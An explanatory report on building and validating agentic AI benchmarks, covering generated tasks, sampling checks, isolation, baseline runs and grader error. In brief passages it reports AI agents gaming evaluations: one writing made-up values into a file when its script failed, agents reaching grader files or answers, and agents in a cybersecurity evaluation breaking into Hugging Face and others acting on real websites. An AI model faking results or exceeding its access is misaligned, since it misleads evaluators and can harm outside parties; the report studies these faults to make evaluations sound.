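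The agent cannot run its own benchmark or consult other models while writing. It also may not change the files that start the grader or add grading criteria aimed at a particular model.

The reviews found problems that the scores could not show. In one run without human direction, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions of the benchmark. The first version failed all five criteria, the third failed two, and the fourth was the first to pass. In another run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed on feasibility. The agent went back to the third version and later produced one that passed, with a score of 43.5.

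Judges also found notes in the task files that gave away the answers, which can make a demanding task look easy. One benchmark cited a textbook chapter, but the file the agent had saved was only the website's home page.

Two solvers stayed outside the loop. Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted only the final ones.

As with Claude Opus 5, detailed human direction produced the hardest tasks for the other solvers. The last two rows are for the benchmark on whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism:

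| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose the subject | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

One sentence barely helped here, while detailed instructions roughly halved the scores, including Nemotron's. The run without direction also failed the reviews more often.

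Human advice during the work also helped. On a benchmark about repairing faulty training code, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92 after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaved. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the final version from this branch and 83.8 on the final version from the branch without advice.

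The solvers outside the loop make it unlikely that the agent merely exploited quirks of the Muse models. They offer little protection against broken tasks, because every solver fails them. Only the reviews can catch those tasks, and Muse Spark 1.1 was both author and reviewer. It may have missed its own mistakes, so people still need to check the finished tasks.

### Whether cheap questions predict agentic scores: EvalBuilder

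A benchmark can have correct answer keys and a fair author and still be of little use for predicting which model will do better at real work. EvalBuilder provides evidence on this. In it, Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan ask agents to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark.

The expensive benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Five agents each wrote about 50 questions for each benchmark. The agents had access to seven models, and three more stayed hidden until the end.

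The table gives the share of model pairs that the cheap questions ranked in the same order as the original benchmark did. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. "Visible" means the agent had access to both models, and "hidden" means at least one was new to it.

| Agent that wrote the questions | Terminal-Bench: visible | Terminal-Bench: hidden | SWE-bench: visible | SWE-bench: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
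| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |

The ten sets of questions ordered 53% of all pairs correctly on average, barely better than guessing. The best set, by Claude Opus 4.7 for Terminal-Bench, ordered 69% correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's questions for SWE-bench show why the hidden models matter, since they ordered 14 of 20 visible pairs correctly but only 3 of 22 pairs with a hidden model.

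Even the best results need some caution. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the three hidden models, so if it ranks high on the original benchmarks, a bias towards itself would improve its results. On SWE-bench, its questions gave all three hidden models the same score, so they could not rank them. With only ten models, a few changes in order also change the percentages a lot.

A benchmark can predict models' scores closely and still rank the models badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's questions for SWE-bench came within 3 percentage points of the true scores on average, the smallest error of all, but ordered only 43% of model pairs correctly. If the true scores are close together, a test that gives every model roughly the same score can have small errors without showing which model is better.

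The format may explain some of the failures. Each substitute question requires a single response, while the original tasks require an agent to explore an environment and recover from its mistakes. But the results do not rule out a cheap substitute, because they cover only one method and a 16-hour limit, and the agents were older than the best models now available.

### Whether agents can write evaluation code: AgentEvalBench

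A generated benchmark also depends on its scoring code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo et al., 2026) tested how well coding assistants write such code. Its benchmark, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 agents for jobs such as planning travel and processing medical documents. The assistant receives an agent's source code, records of its runs and a user request. Some requests are specific, such as to measure whether the agent extracts the right medical terms, while others are simply to evaluate the agent.

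Zhou and colleagues measured success with Eval@1, the share of cases in which the evaluation code runs without errors and produces meaningful results the first time. Code does not count as a success if it gives every run the same score, uses invented data, or treats the agent's own output as the correct answer.

One baseline system had a success rate of 17.5%, while EvalAgent, the paper's own system, reached 65%. EvalAgent adds "evaluation skills", which are step-by-step instructions, reusable code and current documentation for software libraries. Without these skills, its success rate fell to 30%.

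The failures had little to do with programming ability. Assistants without the skills produced more than 12 measures per agent on average, and tended to measure things like response time rather than whether the agent had done its job. They also planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords, so a wrong answer that used the right vocabulary could pass.

When the assistant lacked the skills, asking it to write a plan first made the results worse. Code written without a plan won or tied in 74% of comparisons with code written from a plan. The plans tended to add measures and code without improving the evaluation.

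Three human experts preferred EvalAgent's work to that of an assistant with a plan but no skills in 79.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the skills help, but neither expert preference nor Eval@1 shows that the code gives correct verdicts. Even EvalAgent's code failed to run or gave no meaningful result in 35% of cases.

### A protocol for accepting a generated set

The evidence supports four checks before anyone relies on a generated benchmark.

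The builder should start with a random sample from the finished set and have people check it. Reviewers should work out each answer before they see the key, because a plausible key can influence their judgement. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and 60 items, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 therefore gives an upper 95% limit of about 5%. A lower limit takes a much larger sample:

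| Upper 95% limit on the error rate | Items needed if reviewers find no errors | Items needed if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The builder should choose the sample size in advance. Adding items until the result looks good would make the limit invalid.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error, but they miss some. Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a test with known answers. With reviewers like that, finding no errors in a sample of 60 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 7%. In BenchBench, two people looked for fatal flaws in 146 questions. Between them they objected to five, but they agreed on only one. It is therefore worth using two reviewers, discussing their disagreements and hiding a few known errors among the items to see how many the reviewers find.

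People should also check a separate sample of items that every solver failed, because a random sample contains very few of them. In *MMGist*, these items made up 3% of the questions, so a random sample of 60 would include about two. The builder should report each sample's error rate separately, since adding the failed items to the random sample would make the whole benchmark look worse than it is.

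If every model fails an item, that is a reason to inspect it, but not to delete it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys in a high school exam. Other questions were just difficult, and some depended on an image or on another question. Deleting them all would have removed some of the most informative questions.

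Automated audit tools can search the whole set for more possible errors, but they should not replace the samples that people check. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A. The two models agreed on only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found.

If either sample contains errors, the builder should look for their cause and correct it throughout the set, not only in the sampled items. The builder should then check a new random sample from the corrected set. Repairs can introduce new faults. In *KLEAR*, annotators discarded 14 of the 49 defective questions after revision, including 8 in which the revision had introduced a fault.

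The solvers should include models from at least two families that had no part in writing, filtering or grading the tasks. The builder can then see whether the generator's family ranks higher on the new benchmark than on other benchmarks. For open-ended answers, a judge model from another family should grade at least a sample. If the ranking changes with the judge, the benchmark cannot be used to determine which model is better.

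Finally, the builder should compare the results with those from a trusted human-made set, using models that played no part in construction. These models must not have been trained on the trusted set. Yuan and colleagues found that leaked questions had raised some models' scores on the human-made benchmarks, which made the generated benchmarks look biased against those models.

How closely a machine-made benchmark should match a trusted benchmark's ranking of models depends on its purpose. A cheaper substitute should reproduce the trusted ranking, and its builder should set the required level of agreement in advance and test enough models to distinguish agreement from chance. A benchmark for a new ability may rank models differently for good reasons, but many broken tasks will also change the ranking. To tell which is the cause, the builder needs a small human-made set that tests the same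 ability.

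## Setting up tasks so that success requires the ability being tested

An agentic benchmark's environment can distort the score even when the answer keys are correct. Zhu and colleagues cover such distortions in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they built on their two validity conditions and presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### A checklist drawn from 17 benchmarks

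Zhu and colleagues collected benchmarks that eight large AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, along with some that had won awards at academic conferences, and chose 17 agentic ones. They combined what they learned from these 17 with earlier reports of flaws, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

Of the checklist's 43 items, 10 cover task validity, 20 cover grading and 13 cover reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each applicable item it meets. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in grading in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten.

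Six of the ten benchmarks appear here for the first time: BIRD (database queries), Cybench (computer security), GAIA (general research questions), MLE-bench (machine learning projects), OSWorld (using a desktop computer), and SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs). The table lists the ten task items and, for each one, the benchmarks that did not meet it.

| Task item | Failure it prevents | Not met by |
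|---|---|---|
| 1. State the version of every tool | Good code fails because it was written for another version | GAIA, KernelBench, MLE-bench |
| 2. Keep outside services available | Usage limits stop an able agent | GAIA, WebArena |
| 3. Detect outages and handle them | An outage counts as the agent's failure | GAIA, WebArena |
| 4. Clear all data between tasks | One task changes the next | BIRD |
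| 5. Isolate the agent from the answers | The agent passes without doing the work | KernelBench, SWE-Lancer |
| 6. Freeze the environment | Tasks break when something outside changes | OSWorld |
| 7. Check the ground truth | The grader compares good work with a wrong answer | BIRD, WebArena |
| 8. Check that each task can be solved | Impossible or ambiguous tasks lower the score | BIRD, WebArena |
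| 9. Supply an automatic reference solver | Broken tasks go unnoticed | BIRD, GAIA, OSWorld, WebArena |
| 10. Inspect odd results | Shortcuts and impossible tasks stay hidden | SWE-Lancer, WebArena |

Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench met all ten items, while WebArena met only four. But the number of items met does not show how serious the flaws are. SWE-Lancer met eight, yet an agent could score 100% on it without completing any jobs.

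### Applying the ten items

A task's instructions can state tool versions in one line. KernelBench did not give the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming graphics processors, so an agent could write a sound program that did not run. Cybench met the requirement on tool versions by letting agents check them themselves.

Outages are harder to handle because they look like ordinary failures in the results. If an agent can solve 60% of the tasks but a service is down for a tenth of them, chosen at random, the agent will score about 54%. The harness should therefore detect the outage and stop, so the builder can rerun the affected tasks.

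Clearing data between tasks keeps task order from affecting the score. BIRD doesn't protect its databases from changes or restore them after each run, so a query that deletes a row could change the right answer to a later question.

The ground truth and the task itself need separate checks. One review of 500 BIRD tasks, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that about 12% of the reference queries were wrong. Even when the reference query is correct, the task can be ambiguous. For example, one BIRD question asks for the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one, but the grader compares the result with a single reference.

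The ten benchmarks missed the reference solver more often than any other item, with four lacking one. A solver that runs on every task lets a builder retest the whole benchmark after any change, and lets users test their own copy. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 on their own machines. Twenty-two solutions failed their own tests, 10 produced no verdict and one environment would not build. They do not count these as defects in the benchmark, since their set-up may have caused them. Even so, a user who skipped this check would have counted many of these tasks as failures by the agent.

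The builder runs some real agents before release to look for odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut this way in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, when agents succeeded at one type of attack every time. The agents could reach a server that should have been closed to them. Blocking that access lowered their success rate by 10%.

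Reading the records of individual runs helps explain such patterns. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed failed runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, using the full conversation, the airline's policy and the answer key. They were to attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's requests, and if a fault in the task best explained the failure.

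Successful runs need reading too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce results by running research code. In one, an agent whose script kept failing put made-up values into a file instead.

Item 10 is worded differently in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a one-page version from the same research group, which requires software without weaknesses that let an agent pass tasks it hasn't solved. The group applied this requirement unevenly. WebArena failed the item partly because an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of its tasks, while τ-bench met it even though such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks.

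### How doing nothing beat a working agent on τ-bench

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, uses tools to read and change a company's database, and must follow a written policy. In 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged.

The grader checks the final database and, in some tasks, whether the agent's messages contain a required piece of text. None of the 19 tasks requires such text, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, ahead of the GPT-4o agent's 35%. On the retail tasks, doing nothing scores 6%.

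An agent that prints the entire database does slightly better, scoring 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. The additional tasks it passes require a short piece of text, such as "4", that a full printout is bound to contain.

The 19 tasks can still detect when an agent breaks the rules. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of them by making changes it should not have made. However, passing these tasks does not show that an agent understood the rules.

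### What later versions of τ-bench corrected

*τ²-Bench* (2025) recorded each task's purpose and separately checked the database, the agent's actions, the information it gives the customer, and other requirements stated in ordinary language. Task designers can use these checks to fail an agent that does nothing, for example by requiring it to look up the booking.

Other faults were in the answer keys. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known issues in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks had the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Others were impossible because the date had passed.

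Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026 with corrections to many of the original tasks. Several corrections came from an audit by Amazon and from Anthropic. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks between the old and new files.

But an agent can still get full marks on 23 of the 50 airline tasks (46%) by doing nothing, compared with 38% in the original version. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported 24 airline tasks in which the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and for 23 of them the grader requires no particular action or message either.

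The corrections may have added to the problem. In two tasks about delayed flights, the original answer key required the agent to issue a travel certificate. Sierra changed the key to require none, which is probably right but means that the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged.

### When a policy allows two answers

In one of those tasks, an agent can fail because the rules are unclear. The policy allows compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". An agent could take this to mean that the customer must first change or cancel the reservation, but in the original answer key the customer receives a certificate without changing or cancelling it.

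Cao examined 12 runs of this task by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and all failed. In one run, GPT-5 changed the flights and then issued a certificate for the expected $150. The run still failed because the flight change made the final database differ from the key.

Cao found seven airline tasks affected by such gaps in the policy. The models passed 37% of their runs on these tasks and 51% on the rest. GPT-5's pass rate was 32 points lower on the affected tasks, while each of the other models' rates was about 5 points lower. Cao argues that greater difficulty alone cannot explain these results, because the best model should then have had the smallest drop.

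Seven tasks are too few to settle this. Some of the failures had other causes. For example, Kimi's runs ended in repeated tool errors before it reached the disputed decision. The conversations are better evidence than the averages because they show models interpreting the same sentence in opposite ways.

Sierra corrected all seven tasks by changing the customers' instructions or the answer keys, but left the policy as it was. Cao objects that this produced opposite answers to the same question. The policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but allows an upgrade to a better cabin, and it is unclear whether an upgraded customer may then change the flight. In one corrected task, the customer asks to upgrade and then change the flight, and the agent should agree. In another, the customer refuses to upgrade, and the agent should leave the booking unchanged.

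These answers can be consistent, since the customers want different things. Cao's proposed rule, that an agent should suggest such an upgrade only if the customer asks for it, fits both. Sierra's corrections may therefore be enough for a fixed set of tasks. But a builder who uses a model to generate new tasks from the policy should fix the policy itself, or the same ambiguity will keep appearing in those tasks.

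The retail policy also had two gaps, but they affected none of its 114 tasks because the tools reject the disputed actions. A builder could make the airline tools stricter in the same way, but this would remove part of the test because agents would no longer need to know the rules that the tools enforce.

### OSWorld and the choice between frozen and live environments

In OSWorld, an agent sees a computer screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. Some of its tasks use real websites, and the grader finds information on a page by the names of elements in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites' layout, addresses or functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser.

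They estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on those 46 tasks. That is the most that 13 broken tasks could lower the score (13/46 = 28%), so the estimate assumes that UI-TARS would otherwise have solved all 13. On the full benchmark, which has 361 tasks by Epoch AI's count, the same 13 tasks could lower the score by at most 3.6 points.

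The OSWorld team released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. In *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab tells users of the latest version to compare their scores only with the new results. Epoch AI also warns that continual updates to the instructions make comparisons over time uncertain. Repairing a benchmark while it is in use therefore makes its scores more accurate but harder to compare with older ones. OSWorld 2.0, which followed in June 2026, is a separate benchmark of 108 longer tasks, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

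Benchmarks differ in how much of the outside world they include. According to *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for business software, SWE-bench runs in containers, τ-bench uses a simulated company, and MCP-Universe gives agents live tools for the web and operating systems. A builder needs a live environment to test whether an agent can handle websites as they are today. But live environments change, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tasks, and an agent's mistakes can affect real people.

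A frozen environment is the better default, since most benchmarks are meant to compare agents under the same conditions. The builder can store copies of the websites in the container, as long as the task does not depend on current information. Tasks in a frozen environment still need checking after release. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 container-based tasks and introduced continuous validation. The fixes raised the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, by 12.1%.

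If the ability being tested requires live websites, the builder should run the reference solver on the same day as the agents and set aside any task the solver fails. All the agents in a comparison should run at about the same time.

### Separating the agent from the grader

SWE-Lancer failed item 5 because the agent could access the files the grader relied on. Telling the agent not to touch such files is weak protection, as the made-up values in CORE-Bench suggest. Three design rules are more reliable.

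The grader should run in a fresh environment. When the agent stops, the harness copies only the requested work, such as a patch or a report, into a clean container and adds the tests there. Nothing else the agent changed can then affect the result. This is difficult when the task is to configure a whole system, so the grader should then examine a copy of the system from outside, using its own tools.

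An agent should not have access to the answers until it has finished. This includes the reference solution, the tests, the expected values and any notes that explain them, as well as copies online if the agent can use the internet. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that a browser agent had come across a benchmark's data and answers online, though in one such run, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent continued without using the answer.

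The agent should have only the permissions that the task requires. An agent that has to fix a Python program needs to edit and run that program, but it seldom needs administrator rights or full internet access. The builder can start with no permissions and add each one only when the reference solution fails without it. The builder may then need to add a few more, since another valid solution could require a tool that the reference solution does not use.

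Wang, Li and colleagues audited ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026) and reported flaws of this kind in all of them. On the four with sounder basic designs, repairs reduced the share of affected tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

Poor isolation can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations in October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions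 on real websites.

### Three baseline runs before release

Before release, the builder should run the complete benchmark with an agent that does nothing, an agent that guesses, and the reference solution. These runs take few resources compared with testing real agents, but only GAIA, among the ten benchmarks in the checklist study, had published results for a trivial agent.

An agent that does nothing should score zero. As in the acceptance gate, if such an agent passes a task, the builder should repair the task, or add a further check if the right outcome is to change nothing.

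If some of these tasks have to stay, subtracting the baseline from every score is misleading. The GPT-4o agent on τ-bench would get 35 − 38 = −3 points, although it completed some tasks that an idle agent could not. It is clearer to report two scores, one for the 31 tasks an idle agent fails and one for the 19 it passes.

A guessing agent gives the same easy response to every task or picks at random from the possible answers. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, and the agent should report this, so an agent that always answers "infeasible" should score about 8%. On 100 questions with four equally likely answers, an agent that guesses at random will usually get 17 to 33 right. If guessing does much better than expected, one answer may be too common or the grader may be accepting wrong answers.

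Each task's reference solution should pass on every run. Zhang and colleagues ran 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each. On 138 of them, the reference patch always passed and an empty patch always failed. They excluded the other two, both from SymPy, because the results changed between runs.

The three runs should also be done on a machine that was not used to build the benchmark, since the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 often failed when Zhang and colleagues moved them to other machines. A task can pass these checks and still be ambiguous. On the original τ-bench task about the $150 certificate, an idle agent fails and the reference solution passes, yet all 12 agent runs that Cao examined failed. When capable agents keep failing a task that passes its baseline checks, the builder should read their conversations before calling the task hard.

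## Grading outcomes correctly

Even a sound task in an isolated environment needs a grader that accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones. Every grading method makes some mistakes, which can change agents' rankings as well as their scores.

### How wrong grades reverse a ranking

As before, the score depends on the true rate *p*, the false-pass rate *a* (among failures) and the false-fail rate *b* (among successes):

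observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose two agents take the same benchmark:

| | True rate *p* | False-pass rate *a* | False-fail rate *b* | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 20% | 10% | 55.0% |
| Agent B | 55% | 2% | 10% | 50.4% |

Agent B solves more tasks, but agent A scores 4.6 points higher because the grader passes a fifth of A's failures. This could happen if A submits plausible but wrong work when it gets stuck, while B reports that it could not finish.

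If the error rates are the same for both agents, and *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, the agents stay in the right order and the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. But a small difference in the error rates between agents can hide real progress. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of an LLM judge with a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 10%. If the false-fail rate is three points higher for a new version of a system, a real improvement from 63% to 65% looks like a drop of 0.25 points.

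Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out which way the errors push a single score. It is too high if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and too low if *p* is above it. With *a* at 30% and *b* at 10%, the crossover is at 75%. They also turn the formula round to recover the true rate:

*p* = (observed pass rate − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*).

For agent A, this gives (0.55 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.50. The correction works only if the builder knows *a* and *b* for each agent, which requires people to check a sample of its runs.

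In practice, a grader's error rate can differ between set-ups of the same agent. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the failed runs of a GPT-5.5 agent on 165 WebArena tasks. In each of four set-ups, they found 9 to 14 successes that the automatic grader had rejected, enough to raise the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In one comparison, the agent passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25, so the extra steps seemed to hurt. The review raised these totals to 58 and 57, because the grader had rejected 16% of the successes under the shorter limit and 25% under the longer one.

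Gan and colleagues changed failures to passes but did not look for wrong passes, so their corrected scores may be slightly too high.

### Choosing a grading method

The table sorts the grading items from Zhu and colleagues' checklist by method.

| Method | Choose it when | Typical false pass | Typical false fail | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | The answer is a short fact | A reply that lists every possible answer | A right answer in different words | Allow for equivalent wording, extra words and "not"; prevent listing and guessing; state the required format |
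| Unit tests | Each function has an exact required behaviour | Code that breaks on an untested input | Code that lacks a name the tests expect | Have people check the tests; measure their quality, for example by coverage |
| Fuzz tests | A trusted program can supply the right outputs | Code that breaks on inputs the generator never produces | Harmless rounding differences | Cover edge cases and all relevant kinds of input; use inputs that affect the output |
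| End-to-end tests | The whole application has to work | A fault in a part that no test uses | A correct page that loads too slowly | Exercise all relevant parts; remove results that depend on chance |
| Comparison of states | The task changes files or records | The expected state without the work, or damage elsewhere | A valid end state that the builder did not foresee | Include all valid end states; check what should stay the same; avoid trivial targets |
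| Quality score | Results can only be better or worse | A score that rises without better work | Good work just below the pass mark | Choose a measure that agents cannot exploit |
| LLM judge | Only the meaning of the result matters | A confident but wrong answer | A correct but unusual answer | Show the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people; resist manipulation |

Code should check whatever it can check exactly, and an LLM judge should grade the rest. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two methods on 120 runs of agents using desktop software. Code that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 runs, while an LLM judge given the same list of requirements agreed on 95. The judge saw only part of a terminal's output, for example, and had to infer the rest.

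Grading code can also be unreliable, especially when a model writes it. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates computer tasks together with executable graders, but the graders agreed with expert reviewers on only 82.5% of 160 runs.

### String matching

*WebChoreArena* (2025) describes the three ways WebArena grades written answers. An "exact match" requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer. A "must include" check passes any reply that contains the reference answer. A "fuzzy match" uses a language model to check whether the reply and the reference answer mean the same thing.

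Exact matching is strict, so the instruction should state the expected format. Otherwise, the agent has to guess. When the format is stated, Zhu and colleagues count a reply in the wrong format as a real failure. They cite an earlier finding that unstated assumptions about the format of mathematical answers lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

A "must include" check passes any reply that contains the reference answer, so if the answer is "yes", the reply "yes or no" passes. An agent on WebArena can also pass by copying out everything on a page that contains the answer. A longer reference answer makes guessing harder but doesn't stop copying, so the builder also needs to limit the length of the reply or ask for the answer in a separate field.

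The fuzzy match can accept wrong answers. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, although the reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge also passes empty replies on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". A program could have caught the first mistake by requiring a single number, and the second by requiring an explicit statement that the task is impossible.

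Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading inflates scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Gan and colleagues found that it also rejects some successful attempts, and that strict formatting requirements are a common cause.

### Unit tests that accept wrong code

A unit test runs one function and compares the result with what the programmer expects. The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to confirm their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes an AI agent might make.

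One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The function `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, should handle missing data. The original test removes *x* and *y* from the same rows. One agent's patch passes this test but raises an error if only *x* is missing.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps automatically. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran these on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

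They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 tasks (7.7%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of bug fixes. Among patches that had previously passed these tasks, 92 of 584 (15.7%) failed the new tests on Verified, and 170 of 599 (28.4%) failed them on Lite.

Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that reads the test logs. The original program mishandled tests whose log entries ran over several lines, so some failures weren't counted. On Verified, the repair exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed. The extra tests brought the total to 169, so the log-reading fault accounted for nearly half of the wrong passes.

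The two corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard (24%) and 18 of the 44 on Lite (41%). Zhu and colleagues describe the Verified result as 24% of the top 50 positions. The 45 Verified agents had 169 wrong patches, an average of fewer than four each, so their scores fell by only about 0.75 percentage points on average. Many ranks still changed because the agents were so close together. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

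The 5.2% is a minimum because the method only works on tasks with at least one patch that passed the original tests, which excludes the 18% of Verified tasks that no agent had solved. A stronger model might also write better tests than GPT-4o. Generating the tests cost $1.60 per task, or about $800 for a benchmark of 500, which is cheap compared with the human review that produced SWE-bench Verified.

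The checklist also recommends measuring tests by coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage shows which code no test runs, but it probably would not have revealed the seaborn fault, because a test can run every line of a function without trying every combination of missing values.

### Unit tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the opposite fault. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

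- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the code that a correct solution does not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the description never mentions.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has tests that are too narrow. A user wants pylint's diagrams to show the type hints in the code. The real fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test checks a diagram.

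The tests for one SymPy task check more than its description asks for. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division. The original pull request resolved three issues with the function, but the task describes only one, a missing root of zero. The tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the described issue can still fail.

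The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct work make a task look hard, so they are more common in this selection than in the full benchmark. The flawed tasks in it number about 82, or 16.4% of all 500. The other 362 tasks probably have few tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently, but they may have tests that accept wrong work.

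Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its tasks have errors. Even if only 16.4% of the tasks are flawed, an agent that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time of OpenAI's review, 80.9%. Some models passed flawed tasks anyway, apparently because they had memorised details of the real fixes.

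Adding tests to catch wrong code can also make a benchmark reject correct code. UTBoost has this risk because it treats the reference solution's behaviour as correct even where the issue leaves a choice open, and only human review prevents the reference solution's choice from becoming a requirement. Builders can reduce the risk by keeping several correct solutions for each task, written in different ways, along with some wrong ones. After each change to the tests, they can check that the tests still accept all the correct solutions and reject all the wrong ones.

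The task instruction can also prevent some false failures. Epoch AI tells agents not to modify a project's tests. Without this warning, an agent might reasonably rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader uses the original tests.

### Fuzz tests and KernelBench

A fuzz test generates random inputs, runs both the agent's program and a trusted reference program on them, and compares the outputs. A builder can try thousands of inputs because nobody has to write down the expected results. The comparison needs to allow for small rounding differences, since two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order.

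The test inputs must also be varied enough. KernelBench's programs work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Its fuzz tests changed the numbers but not the arrays' shape or memory layout, so a program could pass even if it failed on other shapes.

The output of some functions also hardly depends on the input. One subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If all the random numbers are below 2, the answer is always zero, so a program can pass by returning zero without reading its input. Another turns *n* numbers into shares that add up to 1 and then takes their average, which is always 1/*n*.

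To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated programs and write tests that would expose them. After checking these tests by hand, they ran them on a published collection of programs that agents had written for KernelBench. The share of correct programs was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench's tests had indicated.

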